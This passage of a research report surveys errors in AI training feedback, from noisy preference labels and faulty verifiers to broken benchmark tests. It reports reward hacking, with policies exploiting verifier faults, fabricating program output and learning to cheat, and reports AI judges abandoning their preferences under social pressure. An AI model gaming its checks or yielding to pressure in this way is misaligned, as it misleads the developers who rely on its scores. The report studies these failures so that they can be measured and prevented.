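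Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. In another version, the models' first answers gave a choice without reasons. Acceptance then rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1, but six models still caught nearly every false claim. Some models may have been relying on their earlier reasons, while others could go back to the responses themselves.

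The models changed their choice much more often under pressure, when the experimenter correctly stated which response they had chosen but said the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the thirteen models for which Wu had clean data, the median switching rate was 91.4%. Models that could correctly recall their choice still abandoned it, so failure to notice a discrepancy doesn't explain the result.

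However, abandoning a preference does not necessarily mean leaving an error uncorrected. If two responses are about equally good, another person's opinion is a reasonable basis for changing one's mind. The pressure condition would be a better test of known errors if it used arithmetic or factual questions that the model had already answered correctly. A developer that uses AI judges should still avoid telling them which verdict it expects. Wu also trained reward models on reversed labels and found that standard accuracy checks barely detected the damage.

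### Whether AI help makes people better checkers

An AI critic that makes checking easier can also mislead people who rely on it. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using sentences from real chatbot responses. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

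The researchers tested whether the AI could still help people with those 280 sentences. Showing its search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. The overall gain was not significant. Showing two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-round debate, didn't help, and accuracy was 64.9%.

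Other comparisons of people with and without AI help are also mixed. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an earlier AI critic, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, found that AI-assisted teams did no better than people working without AI at assessing whether social science results could be reproduced.

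Assistance can stop helping people once they have practised the task. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 hard sentences, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full set of AI reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer that tests an AI critic on new labellers could therefore give experienced labellers a tool that makes them less accurate.

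Before that improvement, the best arrangement used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people with search results and quotations where it wasn't. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 91.3%, removing about 67 errors. At about five ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, removing each error took roughly an hour and a half of human work, which costs about £13 at £9 an hour. The arrangement would therefore pay for itself only if each of those errors did the developer at least £13 of harm.

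## Training experiments with errors left in the signal

Whether it is reasonable to leave an error alone depends heavily on L, the harm the error does. The calculations so far have assumed a value for L, but researchers can measure it by training copies of the same model on clean and faulty feedback and comparing the results. Most of these experiments use RLVR, because an experimenter with a reliable verifier can add errors to its feedback at whatever rate they choose.

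### How random errors scale the learning signal

The factor J is a right answer's average lead in reward over a wrong one. With a false-positive rate FP and a false-negative rate FN, a right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, so

J = 1 − FP − FN

Only this difference, J, matters, because the algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group. If the policy gets a problem right with probability a, the average reward in a large group is FP + J × a. Right answers have an average reward of FP + J, which is J × (1 − a) above the group average, and wrong answers have an average reward of FP, which is J × a below it. With a perfect verifier these gaps would be 1 − a and a, so random errors multiply both by J. The algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the training weights but not their sign.

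In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tried several values of J while training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They ran each program against tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives its accuracy after training and the two gaps for a problem the policy gets right half the time.

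| FP | FN | J | Right answers, relative to group average | Wrong answers, relative to group average | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 18.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.16% |

The gap of 0.05 in the last row is small, but it favours wrong answers at every step, and nothing offsets it. Rad and colleagues add that a failing model may write answers so long that the system cuts them off and scores them zero, which would lower J further.

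In their theory, a policy with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as one trained with a perfect verifier, but takes about 1/J times as long. If a clean training run costs $100,000, errors that lower J to 0.7 add about $43,000 of computing time, so removing them is worth at most that much. The experiment can't confirm that noisy runs catch up, because it ended after 1,410 steps with them still behind. The theory also implies that if developers use the common penalty for straying from the starting model, a policy trained on a noisier signal settles at a lower accuracy, however long the training lasts.

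Even when errors are random, results at the same J can depend on the type of error. At J = 0.3, the Python model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The division by the standard deviation explains part of this gap. In groups of eight, on a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, right answers keep about 33% of their usual lead in training weight with false negatives and about 27% with false positives. False positives did less harm in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), where OLMo3-7B, trained on arithmetic at J = 0.5, scored 87.4% with only false positives and 80.0% with only false negatives.

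### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Lv and colleagues (2025), whose figures Gupta and Joshi report, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and right ones didn't. Averaged over all questions, J was only 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, J was zero and the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

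Some of Qwen's improvement may have had little to do with the rewards. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One suggested explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If a model can gain 21 points from rewards that contain no information, a good score on the same test is weak evidence that flipped rewards do no harm. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

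Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged an earlier finding that training on entirely wrong answer keys works nearly as well as training on correct ones. They looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had missed equivalent ways of writing the same answer. After rechecking the whole set with AI models and by hand, they removed 16.4% of it.

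Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers left it 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, no better than rewarding any answer in the required format. The average loss across several mathematics tests grew from 1.5 points when 10% of answers were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Zhu and Kang conclude that there is no safe threshold. Chance could easily produce a 1.5-point loss on tests of this size, but the steady increase with the share of wrong answers makes it more credible that the errors caused the loss. A developer could still reasonably accept a 1.5-point loss if removing the errors would cost more than the lost accuracy is worth.

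The difference in which wrong answers earned rewards helps reconcile the two results. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a question, every wrong answer to it earned a reward, so the rewards were spread over many mistakes. Zhu and Kang's faulty answer keys contained answers the model had given, so training rewarded mistakes it was already likely to make. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. After training, it solved fewer problems than before when given several attempts at each.

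The effect of errors also depends on training settings. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study had turned off a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy, and restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. In another study, flipping the rewards of whole groups of answers at rates up to 15% kept the best score within 2 points of clean training, while training with 10% of individual verdicts flipped lost 3.0 to 4.7 points. A developer can't safely apply a tolerance figure from a study with a different model, different settings or a different kind of error.

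Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made in ordinary work. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found faults in 372 of them. One researcher corrected each faulty example and another verified the correction. Five models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the original set. Both sets had 600 examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding more uncorrected examples would have worked as well. But with 62% of the examples faulty and only 600 to check, correction seems worth the effort.

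### Errors the policy can exploit

The formula for J treats the error rates as fixed, but a policy may learn to produce the outputs that a verifier gets wrong. Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums of long decimals, for which a program can always compute the true answer. In each run they gave the verifier one deliberate fault. One faulty verifier accepted any response that contained a particular irrelevant word, even if its answer was wrong. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier, 82.2% with one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 0.6% with the one that accepted the irrelevant word.

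The model tended to use this word when it wrote a computer program instead of working through the sum. It could not run the program, so it made up the output. Rewarding the word during training therefore reinforced a way of answering that was nearly always wrong.

This is hard to predict from the initial error rate. Suppose a policy is initially right 20% of the time, and the word appears in 5% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. FP is then 5% and J is 0.95, so under the theory of random errors, learning should be almost normal. But responses with the word always earn the reward, while those without it earn it only about 21% of the time, so training makes the word more common. As it spreads, FP rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Eventually every response in a group earns the same reward, so all the training weights are zero and training can't move the policy back towards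 right answers.

Another word did less harm. The model learned to put it before its usual working, which was mostly correct, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Training stalled because the verifier now accepted everything, but the model had not learned a worse method.

Egashira and colleagues separate the two cases by calculating a feature's conditional advantage, the average training weight that responses with the feature would get from a perfect verifier. It is negative if those responses are worse than the rest. Accuracy collapsed when a rewarded phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. It plateaued when a common phrase had a positive one. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. For example, two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of initial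 responses and left the model 2% accurate, while the second appeared in 5.9% and left it 89% accurate.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can harm training more. One faulty verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers made it accept wrong answers on only one side, it accepted fewer of them at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the policy learned to aim too high or too low.

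False negatives were much less dangerous, even when they were very common. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, but later. A policy can learn to avoid a false negative while still getting the sum right. But if a verifier rejects every answer to some type of question, the policy can't learn anything from those questions.

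Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model being trained. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never produced the first word during training, so the error did it no harm. An error that is harmless with one model could therefore ruin a training run with another.

Partial checking helped a lot. When the faulty verifier accepted only half of the responses with the first word, the policy stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally. A checker that caught half of the exploits would have about the same effect. Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten largely rescued the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on half of the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct work.

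These faults were artificial, but similar failures occur with real verifiers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against an AI judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, incomplete program tests let wrong code through and raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. The policy had not learned to produce more of the wrong code that passed. Leaving the test errors uncorrected would have been reasonable, but leaving the judge's fault would have wasted about half the runs. A developer couldn't distinguish these situations from the false-positive rate alone and would have to track the verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs during training.

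### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. Wu measured the damage partly by the margin, which is how much higher the reward model scores the preferred answer on average. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for one with 2 billion. The formula that links labels to scores gives a similar figure, with random reversals of about 20% of labels halving a true lead of 2 points.

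Developers more often look at accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model prefers the same answer as the labeller. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed, and it fell to the 50% expected from guessing only when half the labels were wrong.

Accuracy changes so little because it depends only on which answer scores higher. If the better answer's lead in reward shrinks from 2 points to 1, the pair still counts as correct. With 1,000 held-out pairs, chance typically moves accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, enough to hide a fall of 0.9 points. Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. At 10% corruption, 11% of the reward model's preferences flipped. For accuracy to fall by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

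A developer who looked only at the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels would conclude that the errors do almost no harm and that correcting them is a waste of money. Accuracy is even less informative when labellers share a bias. If they favour long answers, the held-out labels contain the same bias, and a reward model that learns it scores higher on the test.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because the damage comes from changes in the ranking of answers. If every margin halves, the ranking stays the same, and an algorithm that divides by the group's standard deviation restores the original scale. Wu tested for such changes by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the answer that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers.

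The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared when half the labels were reversed. But every corrupted reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This was bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the first. A developer tracking those scores would have seen steady improvement even where there was none. At 50% corruption, the scores were also more closely related to answer length than the clean model's scores were.

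Errors on close calls did the most damage. In two further tests, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the largest margins in one test and the smallest in the other. Reversing the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing the closest ones changed 40% of preferences, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. This is a problem for developers because labellers are most likely to make mistakes on close calls, and checkers find those mistakes the hardest to prove. Wu also used a model trained on the original labels as the standard of comparison, and those labels contain errors too.

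Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required several trained reward models or a reference known to be clean. A developer therefore has to spend money on checking before it can learn whether further checking would be worth the cost.

### Training objectives that allow for errors

If a developer knows how often its labels are wrong, it can adjust the training formula instead of the labels. Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, is an example. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. As Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, set out, it calculates a margin for each pair,

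m = β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model and β is a constant. Training minimises the loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), which raises the probability of A relative to B. If the label is wrong, it raises the probability of the worse answer.

Suppose a share ε of labels flip at random. Robust DPO replaces the loss with

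[(1 − ε) × ℓ(m) − ε × ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label. When 10% of labels are wrong, the new loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over right and wrong labels, the new loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given.

This could save a lot of checking, because a developer can estimate a 10% error rate to within about 2 points by checking about 900 labels, even if the dataset has 100,000. But the new formula is right only on average, and it can't restore the information lost when labels were flipped. With 40% of labels wrong, the two multipliers become 3 and −2, so chance differences between examples affect training much more.

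Robust DPO also assumes that every pair has the same error rate. This is false for the labellers in the earlier example who favour long answers. Where the shorter answer is better, their labels push the policy the wrong way, with a strength of −0.4 compared with 1 for clean labels. Their overall error rate is 10%, so the correction divides −0.4 by 0.8. The result is −0.5, which makes the bias a quarter stronger.

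Tests on real preference data give little evidence that a single error rate is enough. Cho and colleagues compared several methods with ordinary DPO, using three models and seven sets of prompts. Label smoothing, a simpler noise adjustment, won only 46% of comparisons on average. A method they call rDPO, the usual abbreviation for robust DPO, won about 49%. However, they credit rDPO to a paper other than Ray Chowdhury and colleagues', so the result may not be for robust DPO.

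Cho and colleagues' own method corrects individual labels during training. It uses the policy's current margin to judge each label, keeping those that are probably right, flipping those that are probably reversed, and discouraging a strong preference either way when the margin is unclear. In a wider set of tests it won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. In effect, the policy checks its own training data with very little extra computation. This can catch labels that contradict what the policy has learned from most of the data, but it is unlikely to detect a bias that runs through all of the data.

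Labellers can also indicate how much to trust each label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that treats "significantly better" as a 95% chance that the preference is right and "negligibly better" as a 65% chance. If a reward model starts with equal scores for two answers, the weaker label moves them 30% as far as a label treated as certain. This reduces the harm from mistakes on close calls, but also reduces how much the model learns from correct labels. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these percentages arbitrarily, and propose learning the boundaries between ratings from the data.

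Corrections for RLVR have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe one that estimates the false-negative rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. It raised scores by 10.8 points, from 20.4 to 31.2, when the researchers added false negatives that depended on an answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Zhu and Kang gave the same kind of correction the true error rates and found no consistent gain over ordinary training when half the answer keys were wrong. On the database queries, models trained with this correction on the uncorrected data were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected data. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tried these corrections on a false positive that the policy could exploit.

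## Audits of preference data, automatic verifiers and test suites

In these training experiments, researchers chose how many errors to add. Auditors of the feedback developers actually use must first decide what counts as an error, and auditors using different tests have reached very different estimates of the error rate in the same dataset.

### How noisy preference labels are

In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 39% of the collection's labels are noisy. Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that contradict a trained model's predictions, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples as potentially noisy. The estimate isn't based on people rereading those samples.

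Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used an independent reward model to score both responses in each pair from five public preference datasets. In four of the five, the response labelled as better got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged by Cleanlab | Labels the reward model did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% | Not tested |
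| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | 20–30% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | Not tested |
| SHP | People | 47.8% | Not tested |

The two estimates of UltraFeedback's error rate would lead a developer to different decisions. Under the rule for random errors, perfectly checking one label is worth about 0.3 new examples if 6% of labels are wrong, and 3 new examples if 25% are.

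Neither test identifies errors directly, since the models doing the checking make mistakes too. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some labels are arbitrary because the two responses are nearly identical. Their reward model disagreed less with a fifth dataset, which compares pieces of code, perhaps because faults such as syntax errors are easier to see.

The figure for HH-RLHF probably overstates the errors. Pan and colleagues' method scores each response on its own, while the HH-RLHF labellers only chose the better of two. If both responses were bad, the method may flag a correct choice of the less bad one. If 39% of the choices were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of them. Wu's smaller reward model did at least that well after training on labels of which 30% had been deliberately reversed. However, this comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that the labellers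 share.

### Disagreement without error

Wu's crowdworkers matched labels from HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its labellers was also low when the dataset was new, at 63%.

The rate at which two people agree on preference pairs doesn't by itself show how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two people judge it independently, each wrong a quarter of the time. They agree on about 63% of pairs. But they would also agree on about 63% if 74% of the pairs were toss-ups with no right answer and everyone gave the same answer on the rest. A quarter of the labels are wrong in the first case, and none are in the second.

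People may also disagree because they value different things. Wu cites research in which over 30% of examples had diverging preferences caused by systematic factors rather than random noise. *Helpful or Safe?* describes one such conflict in UltraFeedback. The original dataset rates each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version reduces these ratings to a single preferred response. When the more helpful response is also the less safe one, whoever makes the label has to put one value first.

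An auditor can identify errors more easily by asking for a reason that others can check. "This response gives the wrong year" identifies an error, while "I would have liked more detail" usually doesn't.

### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

Some of UltraFeedback's labels were clearly wrong. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each with four AI-written responses. GPT-4 critiqued each response, rated its individual qualities and gave it an overall score. To train the chatbot Zephyr, a team at the AI company Hugging Face turned the overall scores into preference labels. For each prompt, the team labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected.

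In late 2023 Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the preferred responses by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. It found responses that had the maximum score of 10 but highly negative critiques. After identifying hundreds of such cases, Argilla reported the bug to the dataset's maintainers and to Hugging Face. It later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

The bug affected at most about 3% of prompts. But Zephyr's recipe always chose the highest-scoring response as the preferred one, so a bad response with a mistaken 10 was very likely to be chosen.

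Argilla trained its own chatbot, Notus, without waiting for a repair. It ignored the overall scores and used the average of GPT-4's ratings for the four qualities, which changed the preferred response for about half the prompts. The bug can explain at most about 3 of those roughly 50 percentage points, and the rest came from measuring quality differently, although Wu attributes the change to the bug. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Hugging Face's team ran an additional experiment to validate the new approach.

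Notus differed from Zephyr only in its preference data and performed about as well, scoring 91.4% to Zephyr's 90.6% on one chat benchmark and 7.30 to Zephyr's 7.34 on another. Many of the changed labels probably compared responses of similar quality.

UltraFeedback's maintainers corrected the overall scores at the end of December 2023, but this could not change the copies that people had already made. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) still followed Zephyr's recipe the next July, but the recipe does no harm with corrected scores, so this doesn't show that the faulty scores were still circulating. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / argilla-io/notus issues and pull requests*, a listing from nearly two years after the discovery, shows Argilla's own ticket for curating the scores as open, but an unresolved ticket doesn't show that the faulty scores were still circulating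 either.

### Answer keys and the programs that apply them

Auditing mathematics feedback is easier because people can usually agree on the right answer. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited Prime Verifier, a widely used program that compares answers with an answer key. They had a small DeepSeek model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and kept the 226,000 correctly formatted answers that the verifier rejected. Two other AI models then judged these answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found only one wrong answer.

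The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejected, is much lower. There were a million answers, four to each of 250,000 problems, so the verifier accepted at most about 774,000. If it accepted that many and all of them were correct, its false-negative rate was about 10%. The true rate may be higher, because some answers failed the format check and the two AI judges may have missed some correct ones.

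The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. For example, an answer key may give a range of numbers as an inequality while the model writes it as an interval.

Gupta and Joshi report similar results from other audits. Rule-based verifiers accepted 86–93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35–58% in general science. On MATH-500, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the AI judge. If the errors were random, training would progress almost twice as fast with the rule-based verifier.

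Settings also affect how many correct answers a verifier accepts. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common verifiers checked the same set of correct answers, written in different ways, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One verifier accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A policy would probably struggle to exploit that fault because it would already need to know the answer to within one.

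Sometimes the answer key is wrong or incomplete. In the mathematics dataset from which Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, 9.0% of the problems had answer keys that left out a valid answer. After the final round of cleaning, they checked 100 of the remaining supposedly wrong answers by hand and found none that were right, so they could be 95% confident that no more than 3% of the rest were right.

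The 62% error rate for BIRD, the dataset of database queries, could be off by about four percentage points because of sampling error, and earlier studies also put the rate above 50%. The researcher proposing a correction and the one verifying it had only two conflicts to resolve, but reviewing a proposed correction usually produces more agreement than having two people work independently.

The evidence is much weaker for PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of 800,000 labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. Gupta and Joshi give an error rate of about 20%, citing *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on its model for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* in turn cites a comment on GitHub. Both papers repeat the figure without an audit of their own. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists the GitHub thread as a user's question about the correctness of the step ratings,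 with three comments.

If about 20% of the step labels are wrong and the errors are independent, all the labels on a ten-step solution would be correct only about 11% of the time. *DeepSeekMath* cites the errors as a reason to develop training algorithms that tolerate unreliable rewards.

### Program tests and SWE-bench Verified

Incorrect programs often pass their tests because the tests check too few cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80. Measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%, and 11% of the dataset's reference solutions were found to be wrong.

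Stricter tests can also be wrong and reject correct programs. The original tests for MBPP, another set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are harder. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real Python project, and a model must change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after people had screened the tasks for faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

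The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that in 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks, the tests required specific function names that the task description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features.

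The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because models had failed them. The audit found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If passing those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. This makes the faulty tests more misleading, since a model that remembers the original fix can pass by supplying a function name that the task never mentions, while a more capable model fails because it hasn't seen the fix.

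People still use *SWE-bench Verified*. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and upgraded its setup in the same month as OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page, which at least warns readers and takes almost no effort.

Errors in a benchmark mislead people who compare models, but they affect training only if a developer also uses the tests as rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that covered both uses. An automated attacker repeatedly searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and at least 25.0% of those in R2E-Gym, an environment for training coding models. If a policy learned to trigger these false positives during training, they would be more dangerous than the false negatives OpenAI found. The audit doesn't show how often a policy in training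 would find such patches.

One automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents per fixed task. It ran each repair before accepting it, which was important because 61.9% of the AI-written repair tests in the same audit were defective and rejected the project's own correct patch. At that price, cost is a poor reason to leave a fault that a policy could exploit throughout a training run.

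### Faulty data in later datasets

These audits mostly count errors at one date, so they can't show whether errors are accumulating or whether anyone knew about them before the audit. Errors could accumulate, for example, when developers build new datasets from old ones and copy the errors over.

UltraFeedback includes questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model trained on those questions can get a misleadingly high score on the benchmark. Argilla learned of the problem from researchers at AllenAI only after it had trained Notus. Argilla's new dataset avoided UltraFeedback's faulty overall scores but still contained the TruthfulQA questions.

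UltraFeedback was also used to train Tülu, a family of open models, and is part of the Tülu preference dataset that Djuhera and colleagues examined. When a dataset is copied into others, more models can learn from the same errors, and a repair to the original doesn't reach every copy. Copying doesn't by itself raise the error rate, though, and 2,000 faulty examples make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

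Building a new dataset from existing ones can also remove errors. Djuhera and colleagues combined five datasets, using prompt quality and reward-model scores to filter out noisy or redundant examples. The new dataset was 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks. A filter like this removes labels that conflict with the reward model's scores, so it may discard correct labels where the reward model is wrong.

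Models can also pass on faults through their outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models on worked answers, only 1.2% of which involved cheating the verifier. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Labels that share an AI's errors

Labellers' errors could also become more alike as they rely on the same AI suggestions. Suppose an AI's suggestions are wrong on 10% of items, and each labeller corrects half of the wrong ones and leaves the right ones alone. Each labeller then has an error rate of 5%. If three such labellers made errors independently, their majority would be wrong on only 0.7% of items. With the shared suggestions, it is wrong on 5%, the same as a single labeller, so paying for two extra labels does not reduce the error rate.

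This assumes that all the AI's mistakes are equally easy to spot. If each labeller corrected every obvious mistake and missed every subtle one, the majority would still be wrong on 5% of items, but the labellers would agree perfectly. An auditor who relied on agreement would conclude the labels were excellent.

The evidence for this kind of accumulation is indirect. The studies of judging panels found that AI judges share many errors, and the clinicians who started from software's annotations added fewer of their own. GPT-4 scored every response in UltraFeedback, so any bias it had could affect the whole dataset. But these findings don't show that errors in feedback have become more alike over time. Researchers could test this by having several people label the same items with and without AI suggestions and comparing how often they make the same mistake.

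### Verifiers facing a better policy

A verifier could also become less reliable as the policy improves, because the policy's remaining mistakes are harder to detect or because it has learned what the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report several measurements:

| Verifier | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the policy's own answers | Share of rewards that were correct | Fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps |
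| Weak AI judge using a medical checklist | Share of newly credited items that were wrong | Rose from 39% to 65% during training |
| Strong AI judge using such a checklist | The same | No such trend |
| Original MBPP program tests | Wrong programs accepted | No growth over 800 training steps |
| AI verifier without an answer key | Share of wrong answers rejected | Fell from 68% to 17% with stronger models, outside training |

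There is direct evidence that some verifiers become less reliable during training, especially those that depend on the policy's own answers or on a weak AI judge. Gupta and Joshi call it only a hypothesis that the same happens to verifiers that use an answer key or program tests, and the MBPP result is evidence against it.

A verifier can become less reliable without making more errors in total. Suppose a weak model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and the verifier in the last row accepts 32% of the 50 wrong answers, or 16. A stronger model gets 90 right, and the verifier accepts 83% of the 10 wrong answers, or about 8, so the number of false positives halves. But even if the verifier accepts every right answer, J falls from 0.68 to 0.17, which cuts a right answer's average reward advantage over a wrong answer to a quarter of what it was.

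Xu and colleagues say that false negatives accumulate during training, because the share of problems on which the verifier had rejected at least one right answer rose to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another. This share is cumulative, so it can't fall even if the verifier improves. A constant 0.7% chance of a false negative per answer would also bring it to about half, because each model answered each problem 96 times. Early in training, the verifier accepted no answers to 50% of the problems, while the AI judges accepted none for only 35%, so the verifier's errors made some problems useless for training. Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happened to fewer problems as training went on.

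## Laboratory and workplace reports of errors that were known and left

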